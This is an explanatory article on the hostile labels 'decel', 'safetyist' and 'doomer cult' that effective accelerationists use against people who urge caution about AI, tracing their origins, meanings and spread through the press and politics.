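# "Decel", "Safetyist" and "Doomer Cult": Hostile Words for People Who Urge Caution About AI

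## Effective accelerationists and the people they argue with

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its members want companies and researchers to develop technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), as fast as possible and with little regulation. They use several hostile words for people who want to slow, pause, test or regulate AI because of its risks. A "decel", short for "decelerationist", supposedly wants technological progress to slow down. A "safetyist" supposedly puts safety above every other value. A "doomer" thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe, and "doomer cult", the harshest version, refers to doomers as a group. The words spread from Twitter to the press and lobbyists, and then to Congress and the White House.

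### The founders and the name

The best known of the founders is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. He posted as "Beff Jezos", a play on the name of Amazon's founder, and few people knew who ran the account until Forbes identified him in December 2023, as Fortune (2023) recounted later that month. By then he was running Extropic, a start-up that designs hardware for AI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from the same month, he named "bayeslord", an account whose owner was still anonymous, as the movement's co-founder and his co-author.

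Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* preserves the first tweets. On 31 May 2022 the user @creatine_cycle announced the invention of "a new philosophy with the boys", and @zestular, another member of the group, replied with the name. @zestular published a newsletter defining the idea the same day. On 1 June Verdon defined e/acc as what happens when machine learning engineers "have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be the gatekeepers of AI. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) gave the fullest early statement on 10 July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which sets out the reasoning in point form.

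The name is a joke about effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good and is a large funder of work on the risks of AI. The founders have said so. In an audio discussion on Twitter in early 2023, which a listener typed up as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Verdon recalled that the group had bonded over "ripping on" effective altruists and AI safety. "EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them a bit," he said. Bayeslord called the result "a joke label".

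The movement mocked its opponents from its first week, and the joking was also a tactic. Bayeslord said the group had kept its writings short and hard to pin down, which left critics with little to attack. Verdon told Fridman that it is hard to argue with a cartoon frog, and that the founders were trying to polarize the technology world so that a proper debate could follow.

The movement also had a serious view behind it, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the "pmarca" of the 2023 discussion, described and later wrote essays in the spirit of. He distinguished himself from older accelerationists of the left and right, who he said wanted to speed things up in order to break them. He complained that growth had stagnated since the 1970s, and that without growth politics turns into a fight over a fixed pie. When he asked whether this was e/acc, Verdon answered, "Nailed it." In *Tech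 Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova lists Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, among the technology figures who noticed the movement. She argues that its appeal went well beyond AI, to people in the industry who were tired of a decade of public hostility.

### The argument of the July 2022 notes

The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* begin with physics. Verdon and bayeslord draw on the physicist Jeremy England to argue that matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more energy and release it as heat, and that life arose this way. They see intelligence and capitalism as faster versions of the same process. Under capitalism, companies and states compete for resources, and the ones that use them well grow. The aim of e/acc is to advance this process.

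The political conclusion relies on the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem, from population genetics, that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Suppose that half of a town's trade belongs to shops that double in size every year, and half to shops that never grow. Average growth in the first year is 50 per cent. By the second year the fast growers have two thirds of the trade, so average growth rises to about 67 per cent, although no shop's own growth rate has changed. If every shop had grown by 50 per cent from the start, the average would have stayed there. The increase comes entirely from the differences between the shops, so a rule that made them all alike would stop it.

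In their notes, Verdon and bayeslord argue that "over-regulating technologies suppresses variance" and so slows progress, a view they contrast with that of the "anti-AGI factions of EA". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what a human mind can.) Under central control, they argue, regulators see only part of what goes on and rely on simple models of a society that is too complex to predict. Even total surveillance would not solve this, because regulators would still have to reduce what they saw to terms a human can follow. If the people at the top are corrupt or misinformed, nobody below can correct them. In the 2023 discussion, Verdon gave an example from the pandemic. He said China chose one policy for the whole country, while American states tried different policies and could learn from one another.

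Much of this is a familiar case for markets, close to Friedrich Hayek's argument that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. The case does not depend on the thermodynamics, which is the weaker part. The notes refer to following the "will of the universe", and a reader replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. A process is not good just because it is natural. Verdon and bayeslord's application of Fisher's theorem to technology has a similar gap, since the theorem concerns whatever multiplies fastest, which may not be what anyone wants.

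The harder objection concerns failures that nobody survives. Verdon granted in the 2023 discussion that more variance means "more potential for downside" as well as upside. For ordinary products that is a good trade, because a bad shop closes and the others learn from it. But people who worry most about AI think that it carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and such an event would leave no one to adapt afterwards. The only reply in the notes is that evolution will favour conscious intelligence over unconscious intelligence, which won't reassure anyone who doubts that the conscious survivors will include humans.

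A commenter under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described the disagreement fairly. The commenter objected to "smears" that effective accelerationists are content with an AI that kills everyone, and said the two sides really disagree about whether markets by themselves bring AI into line with human interests. Intelligent, well-meaning people can hold either view.

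### The people who urge caution

AI safety, the field that e/acc set out to mock, is research on how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Molly White, who writes about the technology industry, says in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that definitions of AI safety often contradict one another, and that the vast majority of people who care about responsible AI are not effective altruists. The field was tiny for a long time. Asparouhova traces it to groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which turned to the risks of AI in 2005. Asparouhova also describes how the success of ChatGPT in late 2022 pushed a niche subculture into public view.

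Effective altruists and effective accelerationists disagreed about how to improve the world before they disagreed about AI. Effective altruists came to AI safety by asking where money and effort do the most good, and many concluded that preventing a catastrophe ranks high. Verdon's answer was nearly the reverse. Mother Jones quotes a post from his account that calls giving to charity "a waste" and favors investing in start-ups, because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a company does.

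An open letter made the dispute public in March 2023. In it the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI laboratories to pause development of anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, and Elon Musk. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a short statement about the "risk of extinction from AI", and this time leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed too. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which calls the two texts together "the Pause letters", cites a survey of 2,407 Americans in which 59 per cent supported them. Rethink, itself an effective altruist group, ran the survey with paid online participants, so the figure is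 not a precise measure, but it suggests that caution was not a fringe view.

Opinions within the cautious camp vary widely, as the title of *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) indicates. At the mild end are people who want developers to test their models before release and outside auditors to check the results, while development continues. The pause letter asked for more. Yudkowsky thought the letter far too weak and answered it in Time under the headline "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough"; he wanted development of the most powerful systems to stop. Calling all of these people decels obscures the difference between wanting safety tests and wanting a ban. The mild end even overlaps with e/acc. Asparouhova quotes bayeslord insisting that "reliability engineering is valuable work" and that the movement does not object to people who try to make AI behave as humans intend.

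Some critics of AI belong to neither party. Researchers in AI ethics study harms that AI already causes, such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers, and many disliked the letters of 2023 as a distraction. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the May statement "openly regulatory interference". In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the philosopher Émile Torres imagines a map five feet across. E/acc and effective altruism are an inch apart on it, because both expect AI to transform the cosmos, and AI ethics is three feet away. Effective altruists would be unlikely to accept being placed so close to e/acc, but Torres is right that being for or against acceleration is a poor guide to who agrees with whom.

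### How a hostile label works

A hostile label combines a description of what someone thinks, a judgment that the view is bad, and an implied motive for holding it. Suppose a town plans to build a footbridge. A resident asks the council to survey the riverbank first, and a neighbour calls her a "drawbridger". The neighbour is saying that she opposes the bridge and that opposing it is shameful, and implying that she has a house on the pleasant side and wants to keep everyone else out.

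Each part needs its own check. Anyone who asks her about the description will learn that she would welcome a bridge on a sound bank. The judgment depends on what the bridge is worth and how likely it is to fall. Checking the motive would require evidence about what she stands to gain and how she has behaved before. The label makes it hard to discuss these separately. Saying that she only wants a survey leaves the charge of selfishness unanswered, and answering that charge shifts the town's discussion from the riverbank to her house.

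"Decel" works in the same way. Fortune defines it as a word for people whom accelerationists "deem to be hindering progress", which covers the description and the judgment. The motive is less settled. In the 2023 discussion, Verdon said that decels want "top down control" and can have it only if things slow down. A moment later he described gifted friends who had fallen into despair from reading too much about AI doom. Bayeslord saw guilt in effective altruists. Lust for power, despair and guilt are quite different reasons for wanting caution and would lead people to behave differently, but a speaker can use the label without saying which one they mean.

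Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. The neighbour may be right that the woman cares about the price of her house, but the bank may still be soft. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments that speakers have made about AI risk, includes two examples: one speaker attributes talk of extinction to male status anxiety, and another likens it to a new religion. Both could be right about some people, but neither description is evidence of how dangerous AI is.

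Motives matter in some cases. If only the woman has seen the survey and she will not show it, her interest in the outcome is a good reason to doubt her word. And some arguments that sound like attacks on motive are actually about consequences. Verdon told Fridman that safety is "the perfect cover for centralization of power", adding that he was not calling it corrupt yet, only saying that it could become corrupt. That is a warning about what safety rules might do in the wrong hands, and it deserves an answer even if everyone who proposes the rules is sincere. In the same interview he said he had posted anonymously so that his ideas would be "evaluated for themselves", apart from his job and status. That is a fair standard, and people who urge caution can ask to be judged by it too.

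Labels can also change what people are willing to say. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), written before e/acc existed, warned that discussion of extinction risk from AI would get worse if the subject became politicized. It cited research suggesting that climate scientists understate their estimates for fear of seeming alarmist.

All sides in this dispute use hostile labels. "Decel", "safetyist" and "doomer cult" are aimed at people who urge caution, but accelerationists have been insulted often too. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reports that detractors called Verdon's account "unhinged", and a commenter under the blog post *What is up with e/acc* blamed the movement's spread on "cranks, hucksters, and fools". White sees little in either e/acc or effective altruism beyond techno-utopianism, ego and greed. Hostile labels were still in use in 2026.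 Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* presented an interview with Verdon in July 2026 that has a chapter on "doomers" and the centralization of power. In September 2026, Maréchal wrote of "kooks" and "technofascism" in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, and the cult she describes includes both effective altruists and Elon Musk.

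## "Decel": from Twitter slang to a dictionary entry

### An old word, shortened

The word "decelerationist" was in print before effective accelerationists began calling people "decels". The verb "decelerate" dates from the end of the nineteenth century and was formed by replacing the start of "accelerate" with "de-", according to Dictionary.com. The noun for a person is much younger and still uncommon. Wiktionary's entry quotes it from *Occupy Time*, a 2014 book by Jason M. Adams about technology and protest after Occupy Wall Street. Adams used it for followers of E. F. Schumacher, the economist who wrote *Small Is Beautiful*, and of Kirkpatrick Sale, a critic of industrial technology. They hoped to slow life down through local democracy, and thought that national and global economic structures would then stop mattering. They wanted less control from above, which is nearly the opposite of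 what effective accelerationists later accused decels of wanting.

In the July 2022 *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the e/acc founders Verdon and bayeslord answer "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists" but do not use the word "decel". It may already have been in use on Twitter, where the founders did most of their talking. It was certainly routine by 3 March 2023, the date of a listener's transcript titled *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. In the transcript, Verdon and another speaker use the word six times between them without defining it, and an unidentified speaker asks what the "decels" are currently proposing.

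So the founders revived a rare word that already served as the opposite of "accelerationist". The short form had a precedent too, since Wiktionary's entry for *decel* also lists a colloquial sense meaning deceleration. Calling a person a "decel" seems to be new, as does the set of ideas about what such a person is like.

### What the speakers said about decels

The fullest early record of those ideas is a transcript of the March 2023 conversation, which a listener typed quickly and with gaps. At one point it has decels wanting to "kill the variants", where Verdon almost certainly said "variance". The transcript is a good guide to the speakers' arguments but is less reliable for their exact words. Apart from Verdon, bayeslord and Andreessen, the main speakers were Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, and someone listed only as anton.

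Verdon introduced the word in the phrase "decel psyop". "Psyop", short for "psychological operation", is a military term for propaganda meant to change how an enemy feels. Verdon used the phrase for the pessimism about AI that he saw all around him, and he said the founders had designed e/acc as a weapon of positivity against it. In his account, some people spread the pessimism and others, like his despairing friends, fall for it. The speakers suggested many purposes for the psyop.

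| Motive | Who suggested it | Whom he or she was describing |
|---|---|---|
| A wish for control from the top down | Verdon | Decels |
| A wish to share out a limited pie instead of building | Verdon | People behind the "decel psyop" |
| Wealth, and isolation from the rest of society | Masad | Decels |
| A lack of self-discipline, and so a longing for authority | Masad | "Top downists", rationalists and "control freaks" |
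| A wish to be the saviours of the world | Verdon | Effective altruists |
| Guilt | Bayeslord | Effective altruists |
| A wish for moral credit | Andreessen | People who fight progress |
| A wish to rule as philosopher kings | Andreessen | Intellectuals in San Francisco and Oxford |

Andreessen never says "decel" in the transcript. He prefers comparisons with communists and priests, and he blames evolution, which he says gave the human brain a circuit for fear but none for optimism. The other speakers treat decels, effective altruists and rationalists (an online community, centred on the forum LessWrong, that studies how to reason better) as one group. A listener could easily conclude that decels are rich, guilty, undisciplined and hungry for power.

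Some of these descriptions conflict, because people who want to run the world from above are not the same as people who want someone else to run it for them. Masad thought that rationalists experiment with sex and family life, miss the structure they have given up, and look for it in a world government. "They want a daddy in control," he said, and Verdon agreed that some people love being told what to do. Nobody gave an example, or asked whether some people with well-ordered lives also wanted AI slowed, which would count against the theory.

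Masad's remark about wealth has more merit. He pointed out that much of the world still lacks basic technology that people in rich countries take for granted. Someone who already lives comfortably has less to gain from faster growth, and so may worry more about what could go wrong. But wealth does not separate the two sides, since Andreessen, whose views the founders welcomed, had made a fortune in technology and invested in it for a living.

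The pie came from Andreessen's point that politics becomes zero-sum, a fight over fixed shares, when growth stops. That claim can be tested against economic history, but Verdon turned it into one about motives. He said decels hope for stagnation because it would let them decide who gets which slice, and they "aren't builders" themselves. Masad challenged the others to name one rationalist who had made something useful, and bayeslord offered a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. Verdon's model of a builder was Elon Musk, who he said had worked out what civilization needs in the long run, though Musk signed the open letter asking for a pause later that month.

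### Whether wanting delay means wanting control

Verdon did give an argument for the control motive. To control something, you need to predict how it will respond, which is easier when its parts are alike. Anyone who wants to control an economy therefore has a reason to remove differences between its companies and products. By Fisher's theorem, fewer differences mean slower improvement, so control and slowness tend to occur together. Verdon concluded that slowing things down and trying to control them "are the same goal".

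That last step doesn't follow. If the rest of the argument is right, people who want control will usually slow things down, but people may want to slow things down for many other reasons.

A delay can also slow growth without making things alike. In the town with its mixture of fast-growing and stagnant shops, a council that wanted to run the shops might force them all to follow one plan, which would slow the town's growth. A rule against new branches before next spring would slow growth too, but the shops would stay as different as they were, and the resident who proposed the rule would gain no say in what they sold. The pause letter of March 2023 was closer to the rule against new branches, because anyone working below the level of GPT-4 could have carried on trying different things.

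Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, described a case in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) in which the person who wants power is the one in a hurry. Suppose you fear that someone will build a machine that seizes control of the world and kills everyone. You could try to build a less harmful machine that seizes control first. That would put enormous power in somebody's hands, and it can succeed only by going faster. Or you could try to stop people from building such machines, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they would be. Grace thought this second option at least deserved consideration.

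Verdon's argument is stronger against calls for an enforced pause. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, a group that organizes protests and lobbying. The Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore* describes the group's goal as an international treaty to pause the most advanced AI until "representative oversight" is in place. Such a treaty would need inspectors and penalties, so it would give governments more power regardless of how its supporters felt about power. But that power would not go to Elmore, and she wants the pause to last only until more people have a say in what happens next.

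Bayeslord pointed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as evidence of a wish for control. The paper discusses worldwide surveillance and a much stronger form of global government. Bayeslord, who admitted to paraphrasing loosely, described this as Bostrom's recipe for keeping civilization stable and said it had become more alarming as the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried began to put money into politics. Bostrom was asking what it would take to survive if some future invention let almost anyone destroy civilization. A reader can find his answer frightening, as bayeslord did, but the surveillance is meant to prevent that destruction, and someone can support too much control out of fear without wanting to be in charge.

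Bayeslord also made two arguments that don't depend on anyone's motives, and they are stronger for it. The first is the case against central planning from the notes. Bayeslord conceded that would-be regulators sincerely believe in their plans, but called that belief hubris and the idea of planning for thousands of years "laughable". The second is about safety. If a few companies keep very powerful models to themselves while everyone else has weak ones, the rest of society never learns to cope with powerful AI, and a criminal who gets hold of it has a huge advantage. If companies release their models as they improve, people can strengthen their defences gradually.

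This works only if defenders can keep up with attackers, and many people who urge caution doubt that defenders can. But that is a disagreement about how to stay safe, and Grace or Elmore could join it without first proving that they don't want to rule the world. The two sides seem to have got along better in person than the talk of psyops suggests. When Andreessen asked what might turn the dispute violent, Verdon mentioned that effective accelerationists and effective altruists went to the same parties and had interesting conversations. Bayeslord disavowed any violence in the name of e/acc.

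### The ending "-cel"

"Decel" reminds many people of "incel". An incel, short for "involuntary celibate", belongs to an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of a sexual partner. As an insult, the word suggests someone bitter and pathetic. If "decel" is a pun on "incel", people who use it can also suggest that those who urge caution are driven by resentment and failure, without having to argue for it.

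Some evidence suggests that "decel" is a pun on "incel". Torres, writing in Truthdig, called it "presumably a play on" incel. One version of Wiktionary's entry for *decel* describes the name for a person as a blend with "incel", or at least influenced by it, while another version treats it as a plain shortening. Shortening alone would explain the word, because "decelerate" already contains the letters "cel".

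Two related words make the echo of "incel" harder to dismiss. In the March 2023 conversation, Verdon warned against letting "doomercel" people control search engines, social media and ChatGPT. In December, Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* listed "safetycels" among the labels then in use on Twitter and described them as people who put safety first when developing technology. Neither "doomer" nor "safety" contains "cel", so someone added it. They may have been copying "decel" and not "incel", but the result would still remind most people online of incels. It is only a guess that the first person to write "decel" meant it as a pun, but it is much more likely that people were hearing one by the time they wrote "safetycel".

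The pun on "incel" also conflicts with Masad's description of decels as rich people cut off from ordinary life. The stereotypical incel is a young man with no prospects who thinks richer and better-looking men have everything.

### From AI to vaccines and solar panels

The word soon spread beyond AI. In early October 2023 the economics writer Noah Smith published *Don't be a decel* on his blog, Noahpinion. He calls "decel" derogatory slang from the e/acc community, then applies it to much of America. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had just won the Nobel Prize in Medicine for work that made the mRNA vaccines against Covid possible, and Smith thought the country should have been celebrating. Instead, a third of Republicans said they had not had a Covid vaccine, and 57 per cent of vaccinated Republicans said they regretted getting it. He called the campaign against the vaccines "fundamentally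 decelerationist".

Smith then turned to opponents of solar power, who he said keep repeating that the sun doesn't always shine, as if energy analysts hadn't thought of it. He called the 1970s movement against nuclear power perhaps the most successful decel movement of modern times. He discussed AI last, dismissing warnings of catastrophe as the work of a few online rationalists and saying that most people were really afraid of losing their jobs.

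Smith judged decels by the effects of their actions, conceding that most "probably wouldn't explicitly think of themselves this way". That is a defensible way to use the word, but it changes the meaning a good deal. Verdon's decels wanted control from the top down, whereas many of Smith's were rebelling against it, angry about vaccine mandates and distrustful of the experts who recommended them. The success Smith most admired was also partly a government programme. He praised Operation Warp Speed, in which the Trump administration worked with drug companies to produce a vaccine in record time, and the public agency that had paid for much of the research.

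Smith also had a different theory of motives. He thought that a decade of political unrest had left Americans uneasy about any further change and had given resentful people a chance to attack those above them, with the left targeting technology founders and the right targeting scientists. Masad had described decels as comfortable people who looked down on everyone else, while Smith's decels include educated people who are losing social status and resent those who are gaining it. Each description probably fits some people, but they cannot both explain why people oppose new technology in general.

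Two readers pointed out weaknesses in Smith's argument. One objected that the people warning of extinction included a lot of computer scientists and engineers, and linked to the statement many of them had signed in May. "I agree with you on most kinds of technological progress, but AI is different," the reader wrote. People who like vaccines and solar panels but worry about AI don't fit the idea that decels share one attitude to technology. The other reader responded to Smith's concession that some criticisms of vaccine policy were reasonable, such as doubts about mandates for a vaccine that did little to stop transmission. During the pandemic, the reader replied, people who made those criticisms had been dismissed as anti-vaxxers, and this had made them more suspicious. People who are called decels for requesting safety tests on AI could react the same way.

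### Journalists and the dictionary

Later in October Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which he argued that slowing AI would cost lives and that deaths which could have been prevented by an AI that was never built were "a form of murder". In 404 Media's response, *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, the writer claimed to be a big fan of technology and accused Andreessen of "fighting a strawman". The writer had not asked anybody to slow down, but still expected to be called a decel for criticizing the essay.

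General readers began to meet the word in November, when journalists tried to explain the crisis at OpenAI. On 20 November Slate grouped decels with effective altruists as "A.I. fearmongerers". TechCrunch used the word in a headline, *Effective accelerationism, doomers, decels, and how to flaunt your AI priors* (2023). A TechCrunch article from the same day as Slate's gave Musk and the other signers of the pause letter as examples of decels, and said that they still wanted to build AI but "to be more careful about it". A few weeks later, Santiago Cortés explained decels as "de-growthers", which usually means people who think rich economies should shrink. By the end of 2023, a reader could have learned that a decel was a scaremonger, a careful engineer or an opponent of economic growth, three kinds of people with little in common.

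This vagueness may have helped the word spread. Ruby Justice Thelot, a design and media theorist quoted by Santiago Cortés, said that a label like e/acc appeals to people in technology because it presents what they are doing as good and gives them "a common enemy". That enemy doesn't need to be precisely defined, and a loose definition lets more people apply the word to their own opponents.

On 29 July 2024 the word appeared in *New words* (2024), a post on Cambridge Dictionary's blog. *New words* defined a decel as someone who believes that AI and other new technologies are developing so fast that they will probably cause very serious problems, and that people should deliberately slow them down. The post did not mark the word as disapproving or offensive, even though Smith had called it derogatory in his first sentence and White, in Citation Needed, had described it as a way for accelerationists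 to brush people aside. Someone who learned the word from the post could cause offence without meaning to.

The Cambridge definition is much fairer about motive, though, than anything in the March 2023 conversation. It gives the same reason for wanting a slowdown that people who want one would give themselves. Its main fault is that it doesn't quite fit its own example, a TechCrunch passage about people who are happy to keep building if they can be more careful. The same post has an entry for "e/acc", and the example there is a sentence from Yahoo about venture capitalists, founders and engineers who stand to profit from faster technology, so a reader who knew the dispute only from Cambridge would be more suspicious of the accelerationists than of the decels.

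A word can also appear on the blog without being in the dictionary. OneLook, which searches many dictionaries at once, finds "decel" in Wiktionary, Dictionary.com, Acronym Finder and Urban Dictionary, but not in Cambridge.

### A "decel president"

After Donald Trump returned to the White House in 2025, critics of the accelerationists turned the word against them. Emanuel Maiberg's 404 Media article, *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, opens with Andreessen's manifesto and says that effective accelerationists had shot off their own toes one by one. Techmeme's summary of the article, *In backing Trump, effective accelerationists like Musk and Andreessen got a "Decel-in-Chief"*, lists tariffs that hurt technology companies and a brain drain as the economic grounds for the label. The article most likely dates from the spring of 2025. Trump announced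 his "Liberation Day" tariffs that April, and Bruton (2025), in *US tech firms grapple with increasing uncertainty under Trump*, reported on 8 April that few of the biggest American technology companies would escape the trade war.

Maiberg was applying the word to Trump as Smith had used it, for someone whose actions slow technology down, whatever they intend. The joke worked because the accelerationists had helped to put Trump in power, and it also made some sense on Verdon's terms. If decels are people who interfere with markets from above, a president who changes prices across a whole economy by imposing tariffs on most of the world's goods is a better example than a researcher who wants to test a chatbot.

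Critics also accused effective accelerationists of wanting control. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, from May 2025, argues that if people come to believe technology will advance in one direction whatever they choose, leaders can justify almost anything by calling it inevitable. Its example was the Trump administration's use of tariffs to press other countries into accepting Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service. Like Verdon's warning about safety rules, this argument concerns what an idea might allow powerful people to do, and it doesn't show that ordinary effective accelerationists want an authoritarian government.

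### People who argue openly for slowing down

People called "decels" do not seem to have adopted the label with pride, as Tories and suffragettes did with theirs. The closest they have come is to defend deceleration by name. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for "a deliberate policy of slowing down" and argues that this would be one of the most reliable ways to reduce the risk. It points out that if everyone stopped building superintelligent AI tomorrow, nobody would need to worry about the disasters such AI might cause.

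Effective accelerationists called effective altruists and AI safety researchers decels, but the letter is addressed to them because its author thought they were not interested enough in slowing AI down. The author had heard "surprisingly little open discussion about deceleration" among them, and felt that those who did bring it up were treated as fringe or radical. Grace's essay of December 2022 also asked people who already feared AI to consider slowing it down, five months after Verdon and bayeslord had written their reply to the "proponents of deceleration". Many in the field were working to make AI safe while its development went on at full speed, so "decel" was an inaccurate description of them.

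Someone who wants AI slowed may still have good reason to reject the label "decel". Elmore wants a pause on the most advanced AI but says nothing in her profile against vaccines, solar panels or economic growth. Some have even claimed the opposite label, "accelerationist". In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) argues for a slower pace at the leading edge of AI because it would get everyone further in the end. Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a saying popular with soldiers.

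## "Safetyism" and "safetyist": a campus word applied to AI

"Decel" began as slang, but "safetyism" reached the public through a book-length argument, *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018). Greg Lukianoff, a lawyer who runs the free-speech group FIRE, and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, wrote it about American students, not AI.

### Lukianoff and Haidt's argument

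Lukianoff and Haidt first made their case in a 2015 Atlantic essay, *The Coddling of the American Mind*. They described students who demanded warnings before reading upsetting novels and campaigned to keep unwelcome speakers off campus. They called the trend "vindictive protectiveness" because they thought students wanted to punish anyone who got in the way of the protection. The word "safetyism" came later, and the book's acknowledgements credit it to Pamela Paresky, then Lukianoff's chief research officer.

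*The Coddling of the American Mind*, by Greg Lukianoff and Jonathan Haidt, defines safetyism as a culture in which safety has become "a sacred value", so that people refuse to trade it for anything else, however unlikely or trivial the danger. A family that cares about safety might buy a car with good brakes and still accept the risk of driving to the beach, while a safetyist family would stay at home.

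They also argue that children become more fragile when adults shield them from every upset, and that adults who see this protect them more, which makes them more fragile still. They compare this to the way many parents kept peanuts away from their children to prevent allergies, which may have caused more allergies. According to Heterodox Academy's *Coddling of the American Mind*, a summary of the book, they call children "antifragile", the writer Nassim Taleb's word for things that grow stronger under stress. FIRE gives the example of a child who is afraid of the dark. If her parents let her sleep in their bed, she feels better that night but never finds out that she can cope alone.

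Some evidence fits this account. In 2022 the psychologist Jared Celniker and colleagues reported that students who described more distorted thinking, such as assuming the worst, were also more likely to hold safetyist beliefs and to want trigger warnings. That doesn't show that protection made the students anxious, since they may have wanted protection because they were already anxious.

The best-known reply came from Moira Weigel, a scholar at Harvard, in a review for The Guardian. She argued that Lukianoff and Haidt, who had not suffered discrimination, were telling people who had that their troubles were all in their heads. A columnist in Newsday thought this unfair, since the book says universities should respond firmly to actual threats, including extremists who harass students and professors. But a milder version of Weigel's point still holds. If "safetyism" applies only to exaggerated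 dangers, somebody has to decide which dangers are exaggerated, and the people who face those dangers may know more about them than the people who use the word.

The American Interest (2018) complained, more surprisingly, that the authors' own values "do not meaningfully diverge" from safetyism. The complaint has some merit. In The Atlantic they mention the threat to scholarship but set it aside to ask what protection does to students' mental health. Much of their case against safetyism is that it isn't safe, and writers on AI later borrowed that way of arguing.

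### Covid and the word's wider use

During the pandemic, critics of public health rules took up the word. Engelsberg Ideas' *The culture of safetyism* describes a university that banned its students from nearby shops and restaurants for over a month during the Omicron wave, even if they sat outdoors. The claim that exposure makes people stronger, which had been made about things like upsetting books, did not clearly apply to an infection. The complaint about trade-offs still applied, since the students lost a month of ordinary life to avoid a disease that was seldom dangerous at their age.

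Conservatives added a theory about power. American Compass' *On the true nature, and danger, of safetyism* describes law students who complained to administrators about a party invitation that they thought might be racist. According to a summary in National Review, the argument is that when a society values safety above everything, saying that you are unsafe becomes the best way to get institutions to act for you. Officials, afraid of being blamed, then avoid using their own judgment. "Safetyist" could therefore describe either a frightened person or someone who has learned that claiming to be unsafe gets results.

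The word also kept its campus meaning. Gujon (2026), in *Safetyism has made society terrified of disagreement*, still used it for universities that teach students to avoid argument. But in July 2026 a writer in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) complained that critics now use it against any attention to safety, including padded playgrounds and school crossing guards. A crossing guard is a bad example of safetyism as Haidt and Lukianoff define it, because one adult with a sign costs a town very little and the children still get to walk to school.

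### "AI safetyists"

"Safetyist", the noun for a person, took longer to catch on than "safetyism". In *A Call To Rhetorical Arms Against Safetyists*, the satirist Wooden searched Google Trends and two large collections of English text and concluded that "safetyism" had entered the language but "safetyist" had not. He wanted to make it "a dirty word" for people with a "pathological fear of danger". His examples include a father who sets out 200 traffic cones at a school where nobody has been hurt in 90 years.

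People were already using the word in arguments about AI, though. In the March 2023 conversation transcribed in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, the speaker called anton said that certain "AI safetyists" end up wanting mass surveillance under whoever they think is wisest. A reader of the newsletter Roots of Progress went further, claiming that "all the AI safetyists believe in a centralized approach" and that Yudkowsky had suggested using nuclear weapons against countries that failed to stop rogue developers. The claim about Yudkowsky exaggerates a position that many people already find alarming. He wrote in Time that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, and to run some risk of nuclear war to enforce a ban.

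Others use the word without hostility. In The New Atlantis, Asparouhova calls people "AI safetyists" if they follow the precautionary principle, which puts avoiding risk ahead of acting. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his heart is mostly on the AI safety side, uses it as the counterpart of "AI ethicists" in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He defines the field by its concern with existential risk, without implying that its members are timid or easily hurt. Readers who have never heard of the campus debate will take a safetyist to be someone who works on safety, but those who have may picture an overprotected student.

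### "Against Safetyism" and *Boom*

Hobart and Huber (2023) applied the campus word to AI at length in their essay "Against Safetyism". Byrne Hobart writes a newsletter on finance and technology, and Tobias Huber is a writer and the founder of a technology company. The essay appeared in Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, on 17 April, less than a month after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter.

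The opening, which also appears in RealClearBooks' *Against Safetyism*, criticizes the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them. Hobart and Huber say such stories depend on doubtful assumptions: that nobody can build safety measures into an AI or contain it, that natural selection will shape it, or that a superintelligent AI will always turn evil.

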